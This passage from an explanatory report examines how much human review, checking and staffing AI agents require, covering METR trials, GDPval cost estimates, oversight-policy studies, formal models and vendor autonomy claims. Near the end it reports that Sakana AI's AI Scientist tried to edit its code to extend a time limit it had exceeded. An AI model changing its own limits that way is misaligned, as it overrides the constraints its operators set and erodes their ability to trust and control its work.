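The comparison also assumes that somebody would otherwise have paid for the task. An agent that does a $20 task for $13.50 saves nothing if nobody would have spent the $20. When METR looked at eight code changes that one of its staff had made with an agent, 3.5 of them were work the person wouldn't have done without AI.

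### OpenAI's estimates with review included

OpenAI reported in 2025 that leading models could do the tasks in GDPval, its test of professional work, roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) pointed out that these figures count only the model's running time and the developer's charges.

In an appendix to their paper, Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the cost of a task when an expert reviews the model's work and redoes it if necessary. An expert working alone took 404 minutes on an average task, which cost $361 at median wages. Reviewing a model's attempt took an expert 109 minutes and cost $86. Running GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per task, 474 times less than the expert. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the expert's 39% of the time, and the calculation assumes that an expert redoes the other 61% from scratch,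 which adds an average of about $220 per task. The total is about $307 per task, 15% less than having an expert do all the work.

The paper gives the same calculation for three older OpenAI models. A figure below 1 means that using the model costs more than having the expert do the task alone:

| Model | Graders preferred its work | Times cheaper, running cost only | Times cheaper with review and redoing | Times cheaper if the expert keeps asking for new attempts |
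| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o was the cheapest of the four to run, at about seven cents a draft, but it was the only one that made the work more expensive, because experts had to read every draft and redo most of them.

The estimate for GPT-5 probably overstates how much work experts would have to redo. Other experts later rated the attempts that had lost to a human's work, most often as "acceptable but subpar". Only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If experts redid only that share of the losing attempts, the cost per task would fall to about $151, and GPT-5 would be 2.4 times cheaper than the expert. The estimate of review time may also be too high, because it comes from graders who were comparing at least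 two pieces of work.

However, the calculation assumes that reviewers catch every bad attempt. Experts called about 3% of GPT-5's losing attempts catastrophic, or nearly 2% of all its attempts. If reviewers missed a tenth of those and each one cost the company $50,000, the expected loss would be about $90 per task, more than the cost of the review. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge leaving out such losses, as well as the cost of reviewing experts' work and correcting their mistakes.

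In *Counting the Bandages*, independent researcher Lijo (2026) recalculated the time savings without assuming that every failure needs a complete redo. GPT-5 makes the work 3.56 times faster if failures take no time to fix, and 1.12 times faster if an expert redoes them all. The actual speedup for this way of working lies somewhere between those figures.

These models are over a year old, and newer ones would presumably produce much less work that needs redoing. But if an expert still spends 109 minutes reviewing each attempt at a 404-minute task, even a perfect model that worked instantly could make the job only 3.7 times faster. To save more time, the expert has to review faster or skip some reviews.

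### Choosing which cases to review

A company that skips reviews needs an oversight policy, a rule that decides which cases go to a person. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, describe a way to find the cheapest policy that still meets a required level of reliability. They published it in September and work at Scale AI, the training-data company. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the agent on past cases with known answers, and record each answer along with the agent's stated confidence in it.
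2. Consider every possible cut-off for confidence. The company would accept answers at or above the cut-off and send the rest to a reviewer.
3. Using half of the cases, choose the cheapest cut-off that reaches the reliability target plus a safety margin.
4. Test that cut-off on the other half without changing it. The agent qualifies only if the results support the target with 95% confidence.

The reliability of the agent and its reviewers together is:

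reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × share of reviewed cases that people get right)

The cost per case is the cost of running the agent plus the cost of a review multiplied by the share of cases reviewed. If every review costs the same, the cheapest policy for a given agent is the one with the fewest reviews.

Chatrath and colleagues tried this with 16 agents on 750 clinical audits, which are questions about whether something happened in a patient's care. One such question is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to find the patient's normal blood results and the time of the scan, look at later results, check for long-term dialysis and apply the medical definition. It then answers "yes", "no" or one of two kinds of "indeterminate".

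Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the first 375 audits and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. A leaderboard would rank them as equal, but they needed quite different amounts of review on the other 375:

| Reliability target | Audits a person must review, Claude Sonnet 5 | Audits a person must review, GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 71% | 12.0% | 12.5%, and it still did not qualify |
| 76% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
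| 80% | 41.6% | 59.2% |

The difference comes from how well each agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In pairs of audits where the agent got one right and one wrong, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right answer about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Reviewers therefore spend more of their time on answers that need correcting when they check Sonnet 5's work.

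An agent with 72.5% accuracy needs so much review to reach 76% because the safety margin of five percentage points requires the cut-off to reach 81% on the first half of the audits. If people reviewed audits at random, they would have to read nearly half of them to reach 81%. Across all agents and targets, 95% of the policies that the researchers tried passed the second test with the margin, compared with only 46% without it.

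The study doesn't put a price on reviews. If a clinician's review cost $15, reviewing would cost $4,440 per thousand audits with Sonnet 5 and $5,880 with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 would have to be $1.44 cheaper to run per audit to match Sonnet 5's total cost.

### How good are the reviewers?

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers get 90% of cases right, whichever cases they review, rather than having people review the audits. The result depends heavily on this number. If reviewers are right 80% of the time, reaching the 76% target requires review of 41.6% of Sonnet 5's audits and 68.8% of GPT-5.4's. With perfect reviewers, the two agents need almost the same share reviewed, 25.6% and 27.2%.

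The 90% assumption may well be optimistic. Reviewers would see the audits the agent was least confident about, and some of those are probably hard for people too. A reviewer who sees the agent's answer first may also just agree with it. A hospital could check the assumption by having clinicians review a sample of these audits without seeing the agent's answers, then again with them.

The assumption also limits what any agent can achieve in the study, because no policy reached a reliability above the reviewers' own 90%. To reach 85%, every agent needed review on more than 90% of the audits. At the 76% target, Sonnet 5 was wrong on about 16% of the audits that nobody would have reviewed, and GPT-5.4 on about 22%. A hospital might accept those error rates for a first look through old records, but not for decisions about treatment.

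Two of the other agents show why the second test matters. GLM-5.2 seemed to need the least review, at 10.9%, and its estimated reliability on the new audits was 76.2%. But the evidence supported a reliability of only 72.5% with the required confidence, so it failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed because its policy sent every audit to a person. The agent used very few confidence levels, so no cut-off short of full review was good enough.

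Sending every "indeterminate" answer to a reviewer and applying the confidence cut-off only to the rest often worked better than relying on the agents' confidence alone. At the 76% target, this reduced the share reviewed from 29.6% to 21.1% for Sonnet 5 and from 39.2% to 31.2% for GPT-5.4. Across all agents and targets, the average fell from 53.0% to 48.9%. The rule worked because "indeterminate" answers were wrong much more often than other answers in these audits, which may not be true elsewhere. Still, a company could save as much by improving its oversight policy as by switching agents.

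Scale AI sells AI evaluation and the work of people who check and label data, so it benefits if companies decide that they need both. That doesn't invalidate the comparison, and the researchers report results that weaken their own case, including the success of the simpler rule, which they had expected to waste reviewers' time. But the evidence covers one kind of medical audit, and its main weakness is that nobody measured the reviewers' accuracy.

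### When a review is worth its cost

The cheapest policy also depends on the loss from an undetected error. Lijo suggests calculating the loss at which an agent stops being worthwhile, by dividing the minutes it saves per task by the increase in the share of tasks with an error. Lijo applies this to an earlier experiment in which management consultants did a task that GPT-4 was bad at. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. One group with GPT-4 took 26.2 minutes and was right 60% of the time. The GPT-4 group saved 11.5 minutes per task but made 24.5 more errors per hundred tasks, so GPT-4 was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes to put right.

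Lijo also works out when to stop checking. Checking pays as long as the agent's error rate is above this threshold:

threshold = average time to find an error ÷ (cost of an undetected error − cost of fixing it during review)

Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error if a draft contains one, fixing it takes ten minutes, and an undetected error adds ten hours of work later. People should then check the agent's drafts if more than 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%, of them contain an error. To be reasonably sure that the rate is lower, they would first have to check about 350 drafts and find no errors.

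The formula assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate. Lijo tested what happens when the reviewer is wrong about it, using Claude models as both writer and reviewer. The reviewer checked short briefs containing nine financial figures and could look up each figure in the companies' accounts. Its instructions counted a lookup as three minutes of work and an undetected error as ten hours. In one test, 30% of the briefs contained a planted error. The reviewer caught every error when Lijo told it the true rate. When told the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the values in its instructions, it saved about 21 minutes per brief but caused an average of 135 minutes of later work.

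This was a small experiment on one AI reviewer that had explicit prices, so people may behave differently. But managers face the same problem. If they cut reviews because they overestimate an agent, the cost per task will appear to fall, and the losses may not show up for months.

Too much review can also be expensive. In 140 briefs without planted errors, the model that wrote the drafts made no mistakes. Lijo also had a stronger model check 20 drafts, and it changed nothing. Writing and checking those briefs cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write them alone.

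### METR's trials with developers

The best measurements of how long people take with and without AI come from software developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The developers recorded how long they worked, including the time they spent on changes after a colleague had reviewed their code.

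In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced open-source developers expected AI to reduce the time they spent on tasks by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. That figure includes writing prompts, waiting for the AI and correcting its code, so it doesn't isolate the time spent checking. It shows that a company can't rely on its employees' impressions to estimate how much time AI saves them.

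Lijo reanalysed the data and reproduced the 19%, which measures the change on a typical task. Total hours rose by 24%, which is closer to what an employer would pay for. Developers also spent 14.9 minutes per task on changes after review when they could use AI, and 9.7 minutes when they couldn't, though this difference could be due to chance. The trial can't show how often AI helped, because each developer did each task only once. AI could have saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

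The tools have improved a great deal since then, and METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI now reduced task time by 18% for ten developers from the first trial and by 4% for the new recruits. Both uncertainty ranges include no effect, and the range for the returning developers runs from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase.

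METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real savings are probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, even for pay, so the keenest users stayed out of the trial. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take them 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

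Agents have also made working time harder to measure. Some developers started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited, then struggled to say how long the first had taken. A company that used timesheets to work out the cost of review would have the same difficulty.

### What data from 2026 show

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites company records from Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, far more people than METR's trials covered. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but the time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains.

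These figures suggest that some of the work has moved from writing code to reviewing and repairing it, but they don't show that the extra work cancels out the gains. If a team spends 30 hours a week writing code and two hours reviewing it, doubling the review time adds only two hours. The data also lack a comparison group, and Faros AI sells software for measuring engineering teams.

Other data measure how much people produce with AI, without subtracting the human work of checking it. Epoch AI, a research group, studied 41 main contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's agent. It had three AI models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work, by these estimates, on 8% of their working days, up from 1% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper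 limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different. The estimates leave out the time that changes spend in code review. They also varied between models, with the highest of the three typically 2.5 times the lowest.

Anthropic says its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from this that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Reviewing eight times as much code also takes far more hours, unless people give each line far less attention.

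People's own estimates are also hard to translate into savings. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI but that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's staff, who know about the gap between belief and measurement in the first trial, gave the lowest value estimates of any group.

### Budgets and staffing

None of these studies includes a company's actual budget for overseeing its agents, and such figures are hard to find elsewhere. Pan and colleagues' survey, for example, doesn't give the hours or cost of human checking.

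Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. At $50 an hour, that would be $1,000 a week in wages per user. This is only a rough guide to the cost of oversight, because the 20 hours include both supervising the agent and deciding what to build, which the person would have had to do anyway.

Automated checks also cost money. In OODA Loop's *AI agent evaluations*, Lior Gavish of Monte Carlo, a monitoring company that sells products in this area, says that using a second language model to grade an agent's work can cost more than running the agent. The cost varies enormously with the job. Im's model grader, for instance, cost about a quarter of a cent per customer-service conversation.

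Waymo has published one of the few usable staffing figures. Its remote assistants were on duty for 11,760 hours each week in February. Waymo doesn't disclose their pay, but at an assumed $20 an hour, their wages would have come to about 59 cents per ride, not counting the company's other staff.

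## Whether agents need fewer people as they improve

As agents improve, each task usually needs less human work, but the total also depends on how many tasks people give them. Suppose a company's agents do 1,000 tasks a month and people step in once per task. A year later, people step in only once every ten tasks, but the agents do 20,000 tasks a month. People now step in 2,000 times a month, twice as often as before.

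After a 90% fall in human input per task, total human input drops only if the number of tasks grows less than tenfold. Less growth is needed to offset a smaller fall. When interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, about 64% more sessions would have kept the total the same.

The remaining interventions may also be the harder ones. If the average intervention in the example grew from one minute to three, the company's staff would spend six times as long on them.

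### The case that the human part is temporary

The argument that agents will need fewer people as they improve has three premises: agents will make fewer errors, they will learn when to ask for help, and automated checks will replace the people who check their work. If all three hold, human work per task will fall towards zero.

Small changes in an agent's error rate matter a lot in long tasks. Liang (2026) calculates in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that an agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right has only a 36.6% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to about 90%. Suppose a person checks the work whenever the chance that every step since the last check was correct falls to 80%. They would check about every 22 steps at 99% accuracy and every 223 at 99.9%, so a tenfold reduction in errors reduces the number of checks about tenfold.

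The best evidence that errors are falling is the growing length of the tasks that agents can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures each task by how long it takes a human expert, and estimates the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts this length at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate is very rough, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best agent would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026.

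METR published its latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year. But if agents succeed at week-long tasks only half the time, somebody still has to find out which attempts failed. And if an agent makes a tenth as many errors per step but people then give it tasks ten times as long, it needs as many checks per task as before.

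The second premise has weaker support. In the clinical audits that Chatrath and colleagues studied, Claude Sonnet 5's confidence was only a rough guide to whether its answer was right. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) offers a better example in AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and reports its confidence in each part of a prediction, so researchers know when to use another method. Google DeepMind acknowledges that getting equally reliable confidence from open-ended scientific reasoning is an unsolved problem.

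Automated checks already do some of the work that people used to do. Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia has one component that writes proofs and another that checks them and sends flawed ones back for revision, so a mathematician no longer has to read every failed draft. In February 2026 it solved six out of ten unpublished research problems within a week.

### The case that the human part lasts

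In *Ghost Work*, Gray and Suri describe a "paradox of automation's last mile". Whenever engineers automate a task, they find another that still needs people until machines can do it too. AI training has followed this pattern. Workers once circled tomatoes in photographs of salads, and now lawyers write marking criteria for contract reviews.

The sociologist Antonio Casilli makes a similar argument in an interview with Arets in *The myth of automation*. Casilli expects data work to continue for as long as companies develop AI, because they have to keep training their systems, adapting them to customers and checking them for errors. Casilli roughly estimates that there are 150 million data workers worldwide and says the number is growing, though such a broad estimate may well include online workers who have little to do with AI.

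The paradox explains why some human work always remains at the edge of what machines can do, but not how much. A thousand lawyers writing criteria could, for example, replace a hundred thousand people labelling photographs. The paradox also applies better to making agents than to running them. A shop's refund agent could need almost no attention from the shop while its developer hired people to teach the next version harder tasks.

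Even a very capable agent needs someone to specify what they want, and people often don't know this in advance. In an example from Liang, a user gives an agent $10,000 to build an app that earns $100,000 a year. The instruction seems complete until the agent proposes something legally doubtful, or a product likely to collapse after six months. The user then has to state a preference they hadn't thought about. An agent could guess many such preferences, and a general rule such as "nothing illegal" could settle many at once, but the agent can't guess a preference the user hasn't formed yet.

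Someone also has to be responsible for the result. A patient can sue a doctor or a hospital but not an agent. This seems a good reason to expect a responsible person or company to remain, but a weaker reason to expect much human work. A shop can accept responsibility for a million refunds without reading them all, just as an insurer covers houses it has never visited. The shop or its insurer only needs to check enough refunds to estimate the losses.

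### A model in which checking is the bottleneck

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, present a formal model in which people can't check work as fast as agents can produce it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) In simplified form, the model has four steps:

1. Line up all tasks from the easiest to automate (*i* = 0) to the hardest (*i* = 1). The cost of automating a task is *i* ÷ *K*, where *K* combines computing power with the knowledge available to the agent.
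2. The cost of verifying the result is *w* × *t* ÷ *S*. Here *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is how long a mistake takes to come to light, and *S* is the checker's experience.
3. A company automates a task if the agent costs less than a person's wage. It can afford to verify the result only if that costs less than a fixed budget.
4. *K* rises with investment in computers, while *S* rises only when people do or practise the work.

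Suppose agents are cheaper than people for the easiest 50% of tasks, but companies can afford to check only the easiest 40%. Companies then automate 10% of tasks without being able to afford to check them. If *K* doubles and nothing else changes, agents become cheaper for every task, but companies can still afford to check only 40%. The share of tasks in what Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone" therefore rises from 10% to 60%.

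Checking agents' work becomes more expensive if agents take over the routine work through which junior employees gain experience. This extends the problem of lost skill among supervisors to a whole profession. If experience halves, each check costs twice as much. Assuming the cost of checking rises evenly from the easiest task to the hardest, companies can then afford to check only 20% of tasks, down from 40%.

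Catalini and colleagues expect many companies to skip checking their agents rather than have ever more people do it, especially if nobody makes the companies pay for any harm the agents cause. Human work could therefore fall because companies stop checking, even though the agents still make mistakes. An employer's falling wage bill wouldn't show whether this had happened.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that computing power makes automation cheaper but leaves the cost of checking unchanged. Catalini and colleagues don't estimate either cost from data, but they describe ways to narrow the gap, such as better records that reveal mistakes sooner, simulated practice for junior staff, and liability rules that lead companies to spend more on verification.

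Their treatment of time also makes the model a poor guide to hours worked. An investment may take two hours to review and five years to succeed or fail, and the formula uses the five years. Catalini and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the reviewer remains responsible throughout. That responsibility is a real burden, but mostly because the reviewer bears risk, not because they spend five years working on the investment.

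### A model in which new decisions are the bottleneck

Liang's model, published in March 2026, covers a single task made up of *E* decisions. A share of them, written ν (the Greek letter nu), is novel, which means the agent can't reliably predict what the user wants. People have to explain those decisions, check the output, correct errors and divide the task into manageable pieces:

human effort = (ν + checking + correcting + dividing) × *E*

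The terms in brackets are amounts of effort per decision, where explaining one novel decision counts as 1. If they stay the same, doubling the size of a task doubles the human effort. Effort stops growing with the size of the task only if all four terms are zero, which requires the task to be entirely routine. Liang finds no case in which effort grows with the size of the task but less than proportionally.

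Liang simulated tasks of up to 5,000 decisions with two kinds of agent:

| Agent | Novel decisions | Human effort per decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 10% | 0.38 |
| Basic | 30% | 0.84 |
| Basic | 80% | 1.99 |
| Better | 30% | 0.36 |

The better agent makes fewer errors, catches 80% of those it does make and needs less checking. When 30% of decisions are novel, it reduces human effort by 57%, to 0.36. Explaining the novel decisions accounts for 0.30 of the 0.36, so even an agent that made no errors could save little more.

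Liang acknowledges that the proportional growth comes straight from the assumptions, and describes what would happen if each of the five were wrong:

- **Decisions are independent.** If one instruction settled many decisions, human effort could fall by a large factor and might grow somewhat more slowly than the task.
- **Each decision is either novel or routine.** Allowing for partly predictable decisions would blur the boundary, but effort would still grow in proportion to the task.
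- **People have to inspect the output.** Automated tests or formal proofs could remove most of this work.
- **People know what they want.** If they find out along the way, they have to stay more involved. An agent that pursued goals of its own wouldn't need their instructions, but Liang leaves that case out.
- **The agent doesn't learn during the task.** If it did, fewer decisions would be novel as the work went on.

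Liang considers the last assumption the most likely to fail, and the number of explanations an agent needs depends heavily on it. Suppose the agent needs help with its first decision, has a one-in-two chance of needing it with the second, one in three with the third, and so on. A task of 1,000 decisions would then need about 7.5 explanations on average, and one of 10,000 would need about 9.8. At a constant 30%, the same tasks would need 300 and 3,000. Liang wrote in March that no existing system learned in this way.

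For an employer, the amount of effort people spend matters more than whether it grows in proportion to the size of the task. If 3% of decisions are new to an agent that knows the company's habits, instead of 30%, people have a tenth as much to explain in a task of the same size. Liang agrees that a tenfold gain would be enormous. Whether people then work fewer hours depends on how much more they ask agents to do.

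### If agents could check one another

Catalini and colleagues consider what happens when companies use AI to check AI. Verifying a task then costs as much as a human check or an AI check, whichever is cheaper, and AI checks get cheaper as computing power grows. With enough computing power, companies could afford to check everything, and the share of unchecked tasks in the example above would fall from 60% to zero.

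They call this an illusion because the agent and its checker may share blind spots, and they add a penalty to the model for errors that occur together. The size of the penalty is another assumption. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and each of two checkers misses 10% of them. About one error gets past both if the checkers' mistakes are unrelated, but five do if the second checker misses half of what the first missed. The model's main conclusion would no longer hold if developers could build checkers that rarely made mistakes and whose mistakes differed from the agents'.

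Reliable checkers would weaken Liang's conclusion less, because someone would still have to say what they wanted. But according to one of Liang's formulas, such checkers could greatly reduce human effort even on novel work. When 30% of decisions are novel, effort falls from 0.37 per decision without automated checks to 0.08 with perfect ones, because the agent can keep trying until it passes. That is plausible if a test captures what the user wants, although someone has to write the test.

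### What the measurements show

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides direct evidence that human work per task is falling. Researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and asked them to make an AI training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a saving of 45%. This was a pilot with only one task, and its result was easy to measure. All the participants had eight hours, so those with Fable 5 could spend the time they saved making the script even faster.

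Agents do worse when success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and its staff considered none of the tests useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work and none met its standard for an employee. These results fit both formal models, but they may soon be out of date. Cotra, who follows the subject closely, made a forecast in January that soon looked too cautious.

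When AI speeds up one part of a scientist's job, work can build up in another. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who reported that using AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They spent most of that time on more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu adds that 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking AI output, which is over an hour and 45 minutes for a scientist who saves seven hours.

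A growing backlog means ideas arrive faster than scientists can test them, but it doesn't show that laboratories have hired more people or that the ideas deserve testing. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu said that the study didn't examine the quality of the hypotheses but that many seemed worth considering. The figures are scientists' own estimates, and the researchers recruited these scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

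*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a separate study from OpenAI, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics using ChatGPT. The academics followed up on the output after about a third of their requests, for instance to ask for a check or a revision. They did so more often when a request needed greater scientific expertise.

Neither these studies nor Waymo's staffing figures measure the total human work around agents over several years. That total seems most likely to fall where the amount of work to be done is limited. Customers won't return many more shoes just because a shop can process refunds cheaply, so a better refund agent should reduce the shop's total hours. Research and software have no such limit, so people may use whatever they save to attempt more.

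### Where a machine can check the result

Formal proofs are the clearest case in which machines can do most of the checking. A mathematician or an agent writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules. People don't have to read the proof to know it is valid. They still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant to prove, but that statement can be a few lines long even when the proof takes thousands.

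Mathematicians may still want to understand the result. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, warns in *Conjecture Machines* of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. Luong's colleague Alex Davies can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians work to understand them and decide which questions are worth pursuing. Mathematicians would still have work in that case, but nobody would need to spend months looking for a hidden mistake.

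How easily a prediction about a protein can be verified depends on the question. Catalini and colleagues also count protein folding among the tasks that are easy to verify, but checking a prediction of what a protein does in the body requires somebody to make the protein and test it in a living system. Scientists in health and the life sciences told Codreanu and colleagues that they spent a larger share of the time they saved on checking than scientists in any other field reported.

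Letting a model judge its own experiments is a poor substitute for testing. Ding and colleagues describe ChemCrow, a chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell its correct results from flawed ones. Even when a robot carries out the experiment, the result may still be disputed. A-Lab, an automated laboratory, made dozens of inorganic compounds, but other scientists later questioned how it had identified them.

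People may still have to do all the testing even when an agent is better than an expert at choosing what to test. Gary Peltz at Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that could treat liver scarring. He chose two candidates, and Google DeepMind's agent Co-Scientist chose three. In experiments with live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the agent's blocked the scarring and encouraged the cells to regenerate. People also had to test the agent's third choice in the laboratory before they could rule it out. Automated labs may eventually do more of this work, but they are expensive and suit only some fields, and cells grow no faster in them.

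## Claims of full autonomy in marketing

Companies usually have to choose an agent before they can measure how much human work it needs. Until then they rely on what the seller tells them, and "fully autonomous" on a product page can mean several different claims, each of which needs different evidence to support it.

### What the seller is claiming

A seller may be claiming that the agent can do a task unaided, that it does so in normal use, or that the buyer can employ fewer people. For a refund agent, the claims might look like this:

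| Claim | What the seller might write | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | "Processes a refund from start to finish" | Trials on tasks the seller didn't choose, with nobody helping and a count of every failure |
| Normal use | "Handles 80% of refunds by itself" | Records from ordinary customers that include help from the buyer's staff, the seller's staff and contractors |
| Staffing | "Cut your support team in half" | Paid hours before and after, including outsourced work, for the same number of customers and the same quality |

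A demonstration can support a claim about what an agent can do, but not if the seller picks an easy task or has engineers standing by to finish it, as Nate allegedly did. It also doesn't show how the agent is normally used, because a shop may not let an agent do everything it can.

Staffing claims are the hardest to support. Suppose 80 of every 100 conversations take an employee two minutes each, and the other 20 take 20 minutes each. An agent that resolves all the short ones handles 80% of the conversations but saves only 160 of the 560 minutes, or 29%.

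### Advertising and documentation

In 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT's new agent mode could handle "complex tasks from start to finish". As Passi and Singh point out, OpenAI also warned of "new risks" in the same announcement and told users that ChatGPT would ask permission before taking consequential actions. The two statements are compatible. An agent can find a flight, fill in the passenger's details and stop just before paying, which is most of the work. But the user has to be there to give permission, so someone who expected to leave the agent alone would be disappointed.

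Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced a personal assistant on 17 November 2026. *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) promises in its headline that the assistant finds the best product and price and "buys it for you". The German version, *Von Rücksendungen bis hin zu Restaurantreservierungen* (2026), adds that customers keep full control at all times and that the assistant drafts email replies for them to approve. Only a small group of early users had access, and everyone else could join a waiting list. When Klarna described what the assistant can do, it therefore had little experience of how much help the assistant needs in normal use.

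Intercom's pages for Fin differ in a similar way. The product page describes a refund paid "all without a human agent", while the help pages include an approval step. Neither page is wrong, since a shop can set Fin up either way, but a manager who has read only the product page may forget to budget for the person who gives approval.

Agents that write and run their own code can also complete every step of a job but do some of them unacceptably. In 2024 the company Sakana AI claimed that its AI Scientist could carry out a whole research project, from the idea to the written paper. The company's own team found during testing that when an experiment ran over its time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster, so someone has to read the code to catch such changes.

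When a product's advertising and documentation differ, the documentation is usually the better guide to how much work the buyer will have to do, because its writers expect customers to follow it. But claims about human control need evidence too. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether the "human in the loop" takes part in training the system or in its decisions, and whether anyone has shown that this person has an effect. For instance, a seller who tells users they are in control could publish how often users stop harmful actions that the agent proposes.

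Passi and Singh see a more basic conflict between marketing, which sells agents on how smoothly they run, and good oversight, which requires deliberate interruptions. A customer who bought an agent to avoid interruptions has a reason to turn those interruptions off.

### Working out a resolution rate

Sellers of customer-service agents often support claims about how the agents perform in normal use with a resolution rate, the share of conversations that the agent settles. Suppose an agent has 1,000 conversations in a month, and 740 end without a handover to staff. The seller could report a resolution rate of 74%. If 90 of those customers gave up or came back with the same problem, the agent resolved only 650 conversations, or 65%.

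About one in eight of the seller's "resolutions" was therefore a failure. If the seller charges $1 for each conversation it counts as resolved, the shop pays $740 for 650 real resolutions, or about $1.14 each. If 50 of the 90 customers come back and reach an employee, staff also have to help 310 people, not just the 260 who were handed over.

By matching order numbers, the shop can find many of the customers who came back. Those who gave up are harder to identify, because satisfied customers stop typing too. The result also depends on how long the shop waits before it counts a conversation as resolved. A customer may believe an agent's promise of a refund until a bank statement three weeks later shows no refund, and by then the monthly figures may already include the conversation as a success.

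Two sellers' rates are comparable only if both sellers define them the same way. A buyer should ask how each seller counts customers who leave after one message, and whether a conversation still counts if an employee stepped in, as it can in Fin's statistics. Even a carefully measured rate of 65% doesn't show that the agent followed the shop's policy, since a customer who gets a refund they weren't entitled to is unlikely to complain.

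### Klarna's customer-service assistant

Klarna's customer-service assistant, which is older than the product it announced in November, is probably the best-known example of a company claiming that AI has replaced staff. Klarna has also released enough figures to check some of its claims.

In February 2024, Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time employees and handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats (Fortune, 2024). Chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that the company paid outside suppliers for customer-service agents rather than employing them, and that the number it needed had fallen from an average of 3,000 to a little over 2,000. He put the saving at $40 million, the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for those suppliers that year and what it now expected to spend.

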